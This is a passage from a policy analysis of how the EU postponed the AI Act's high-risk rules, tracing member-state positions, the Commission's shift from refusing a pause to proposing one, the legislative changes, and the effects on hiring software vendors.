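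In November, Spain still opposed a delay, as did the Netherlands, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Both maintained that postponing a core part of the Act would weaken its safeguards before they had a chance to work. CADE does not quote an official from either country. Its description of Spain's position fits what López had said in June, but it is weak evidence of the Dutch position.

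The delay that France and Germany wanted would have let companies sell hiring software for another year without the bias checks and human oversight that the Act requires. Discrimination laws and the GDPR would still have protected applicants, but an applicant who suspects that software ranked her unfairly may find it hard to prove without the records that the high-risk rules would require the company to keep. Supporters of a delay talked mostly about the costs to companies and said little about this problem.

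Other critics worried that the debate was damaging the Act's credibility. Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. But Zenner still wanted regulators to apply the law as well as they could. He thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to seem to abandon its plans "when there's just a little bit of opposition". Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who did not rule out a delay, complained on 6 June that the discussion was making companies less willing to engage. This is a good argument against months of speculation or an open-ended pause, but a less convincing one against a single postponement to a fixed date, which would at least tell companies when they had to be ready.

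Some governments accepted a pause only on those terms. At a round table on 22 September, organised by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, several member states called for suspending the high-risk duties because the standards were late. The group's report, which Stieffatre quotes, does not name these states. It says any pause should be "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended".

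The group also warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause led member states to put off appointing the national authorities that would enforce the Act. A government that waited for a delay would be less prepared for the original deadlines, and could then use that as a reason to delay them. Some countries had still not chosen a lead regulator in June.

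## The Commission's response, from refusal to a changed law

On 4 July 2025 the Commission refused to pause the AI Act, but on 19 November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, had left open the possibility of a postponement since early June, and in July the Commission was mostly describing the law as it stood. The EU then took eight months to change the law, and the new dates took effect six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

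### Keeping the option open

When ministers raised the possibility of a delay in Luxembourg on 6 June, Virkkunen told them "postponing some parts of the AI Act" should remain an option in case the standards and guidelines came too late. The quotation comes from AzVision's *EU’s waffle on artificial intelligence law creates huge headache* (2025), a repost of a Politico article. She also cautioned against compromising legal certainty, according to *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

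Her answer left out almost everything companies needed to know. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who co-chaired the European Parliament's group monitoring the Act, asked, "What does she intend to postpone and for how long?" Tomasz Snażyk, who heads the Polish business group AI Chamber, wanted the Commission either to impose the rules or to postpone them, because companies needed certainty.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in the same article that "all options remain open for consideration". The article appeared on 16 June, a week before Kristersson spoke to the Swedish parliament. On 25 June, when Privacy Daily asked about Sweden's call for a pause, a spokesperson repeated the phrase, adding only "at this stage". The spokesperson also said the Commission remained committed to the Act's main goals. Kristersson's call therefore had no visible effect on the Commission's position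 that week.

### The refusal of 4 July

In early July Virkkunen said the Commission would decide on a delay by late August, the IAPP reported. A journalist raised her comments at a press conference on 4 July, the day after the chief executives published their letter. The European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) records the journalist saying that Virkkunen had told Politico that the standards would be ready in August and that companies should have a year to comply once they were final. The journalist pointed out that the standards were not due until the summer of 2026.

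Regnier's answer to an earlier question that day became the Commission's best-known statement on the subject. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," he said, and then, "There is no pause." He explained that the deadlines were part of a law that Parliament and the Council had adopted and the Commission had to enforce.

Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) presented this as a rejection of pressure from companies and several EU countries. But Regnier mentioned the simplification package planned for later that year, and said the Commission was willing to discuss when companies would start following the code of practice for general-purpose AI. When asked, he did not deny that a decision on the delay would still come in August. Agence Europe was more careful, reporting that the Commission was not open to a general grace period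 "at this stage".

As Regnier said, the Commission could not suspend the deadlines by itself, but it was the only body that could propose a law to move them. That makes his claim that there was "very little we can do about it" less convincing.

Five days later, opponents of a delay wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners. They included EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Stieffatre, in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, counted 43 associations, while EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) gives the number as 52 "experts, academics and organisations". The opponents argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, and that even limited changes could weaken fundamental rights and legal certainty. They had a good point about the missing evidence, though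 the standards were already clearly late.

### From August to November

The general-purpose AI rules took effect on 2 August as planned, but the decision on the high-risk rules did not come that month. *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 6 August that it was expected in September at the earliest, leaving companies uncertain and giving opponents of the rules more time to lobby. At the end of August the standards bodies missed their revised deadline, which largely met the condition Virkkunen had set in June.

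On 16 September, at a conference on the Commission's progress on his 2024 competitiveness report, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called the Act "a source of uncertainty" and said the EU should pause it while assessing its possible drawbacks, Euronews reported. His argument differed from Kristersson's, because finishing the standards would not establish whether the rules themselves were harmful. Euronews later called Draghi "Italian Prime Minister", but he left that office in 2022 and so was not another head of government calling for a pause.

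Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee on 22 September that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Around the same time, Politico reported that the Commission was considering pausing enforcement of the high-risk rules for six or twelve months, as IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting* notes. A pause limited to those rules would be consistent with ruling out an overall moratorium.

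The next day, 31 NGOs sent Virkkunen another letter opposing any delay, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation*. In October, Stieffatre still saw the Commission as little inclined to reopen the question.

On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft package contained no "stop-the-clock" for the AI Act. By 18 November, a leaked draft contained one. The Commission may have added the delay very late, but the package consisted of several proposals, and the earlier report may have been based on the proposal on data laws.

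### Why the Commission proposed a delay

The late standards are the best-documented cause of the delay. Virkkunen had named them as a condition for one in June, before the best-known appeals from companies. They would also justify what the Commission proposed, which was to delay the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose AI rules. But they do not fully explain why it chose a delay, because the Act also allowed it, under certain conditions, to write common specifications to replace late standards.

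Several national governments wanted a delay, which made it likely that the Council would accept one. Governments also contributed to the delay by falling behind on their own work to implement the Act. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025), Hanane Taidi, who heads the trade association of the companies that carry out outside assessments, said many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Until they named them, she said, the EU could not officially recognise assessors, and the system could not fully work.

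In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli considers this a more important cause than the missing standards. She argues that companies can show that they comply without a standard, but the Act requires national enforcement bodies. This seems right for companies that need an outside assessor. But a company selling software that ranks job applicants assesses its own product, so the missing standards were probably the bigger problem for it.

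Technology companies spent over €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, according to two campaign groups cited in Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025), which said the delay looked more like "regulatory capture" than housekeeping. The figure covers lobbying in general and does not measure its effect. The chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules, but they got a shorter delay, and only for the high-risk rules. CCIA Europe complained that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model faces extra duties.

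The US government had asked the Commission for a pause in April, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. The evidence that this pressure caused the delay is circumstantial, and the rules that most directly affect American model makers took effect on time. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's analysis, rejects the idea that a "Washington effect" had replaced the EU's influence on technology rules elsewhere, and calls the AI changes "calibration, not capitulation". It notes that strict enforcement would not have begun immediately anyway, because standards were unfinished and authorities still had to hire staff.

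Draghi's September speech probably mattered less than his 2024 report. When he called for a pause, the Commission had already been considering one for three months. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final law, traces the EU's simplification packages partly to the report, which EU leaders asked the institutions in October 2024 to act on.

The practical problems are enough to explain why the Commission singled out the high-risk rules. Political pressure may help explain why it preferred a delay to common specifications, but no known document or statement by a Commission official settles this.

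### The November proposal: dates that depended on standards

Under the proposal of 19 November, the high-risk rules would have started after a transition period, which would begin once the Commission decided that the standards and other support were ready. According to the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, that period was six months for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and twelve months for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never made that decision, the rules would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

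For example, if the Commission had declared everything ready on 1 October 2026, the rules for hiring software would have applied six months later, from about April 2027. A decision after early June 2027 would have made no difference to them, because the final date would have passed before the six months ended.

This was close to Kristersson's "standards first" position, but with a time limit that prevented an indefinite delay. Companies still would not have known the starting date in advance. The Confederation warned them to prepare for an early start, and six months is not long to adapt to new standards.

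Consumer groups objected to the delay itself. BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, told Armangau that the proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That seems exaggerated for the high-risk delay, which also helps small European companies that sell hiring software.

### How Parliament and the Council changed it

In December 2025 the Council asked national governments for their views on the proposed delay, including its length and whether to align the deadlines, according to *EU countries asked to take position on proposed AI Act pause* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Arba Kokalari and McNamara led Parliament's work on the proposal. In June, Kokalari, the Swedish conservative, had asked the EU to stop the clock for certain parts of the Act, and McNamara had asked how long the delay would be.

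Parliament's committees approved its version on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The most important change replaced the link to standards with fixed dates to provide predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a reprint of Parliament's press release.

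Parliament and the Council had hoped to agree in late April but disagreed about AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. They reached a deal on 7 May that moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law.

Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen since March, almost entirely because more members abstained. Kokalari told the chamber that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara, according to the European Parliament, stressed that the law extended "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". McNamara's description is more accurate, since much of the Act was already in force and remained so.

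The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The process took about eight months, compared with less than seven weeks for the "stop the clock" directive on sustainability. This was probably in part because the EU combined the new dates with more disputed changes.

| | Hiring and other Annex III uses | AI in regulated products |
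|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal | 6 months after the Commission finds support ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after the Commission finds support ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law adopted in 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What stayed and what was new

The law did not suspend the general-purpose AI rules or the bans that had applied since February 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as originally planned. Most transparency duties also began that day, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes. Providers of text, image, audio or video generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial.

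The EU also gave national governments another year, until August 2027, to set up their sandboxes, which Spain had pointed to as a way to help companies without delaying the Act.

The main addition was a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies may not sell a system made for this purpose, or one that can easily and predictably produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban also covers anyone who uses a system professionally to make such material, but not people who use one for personal purposes.

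### What the new dates mean for hiring software

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants now has until 2 December 2027 to check its training data for bias, write its technical documentation and meet the other high-risk requirements. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the documentation. Since 2 August 2026, a company whose product includes a chatbot that interviews applicants has had to make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

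The delay could last much longer than sixteen months for some products. Systems on sale before a cut-off date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and that date is now later. According to Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, a company that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others of the same type and model. The hiring company could therefore launch a new version in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the ranking fairer.

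### Two opposite criticisms

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She approves of the ban on sexual images but thinks most of the Act's problems lie in its design. She says the standards have to work in fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Too few assessors are qualified under all the laws that can apply to the same product. A start-up that does not know which assessments it needs may still not know in December 2027.

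She is right that a new date does not clarify an unclear duty. But the extra time can help if the standards bodies and national authorities use it to finish their work. She also probably underestimates how much a fixed date helps a company plan.

Rights groups object that the EU changed too much. EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and others argue in a joint analysis, summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, that delaying safeguards also delays accountability. Companies, they say, are already using AI in workplaces, schools and policing. They also fear a precedent in which companies treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

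The groups did welcome one change to the Commission's plans. Companies must still register a system in a public database if they use it in a high-risk area but decide it is exempt from the high-risk rules, a requirement the Commission had wanted to drop. But they now have to give less information, which makes it harder for outsiders to challenge a doubtful exemption.

The Commission also produced no impact assessment for its proposal, according to Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. An assessment could have compared what companies would save from the delay with what job applicants and others would lose. The matter was urgent by November 2025, but the standards bodies had already missed their first deadline in April.

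### The standards after the delay

According to the European Parliament, the quality management standard was still the only one available in late October 2026. It can help the hiring company organise its procedures, but it can't help the company decide whether its training data are good enough. So the Commission's original proposal would probably not have led to an early start so far. Replacing the flexible dates with fixed ones has mainly given companies more certainty.

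Even if the bodies published all the other standards by the end of 2026, companies would have only eleven months to apply them before December 2027, and the Commission's review would take some of that time. Almega had said companies generally need up to two years. Under recital 40 of the amending regulation, the Commission should have standards and other support in place "in due time", but the recital sets no deadline. The high-risk rules will apply on the new dates whether or not the standards are finished.
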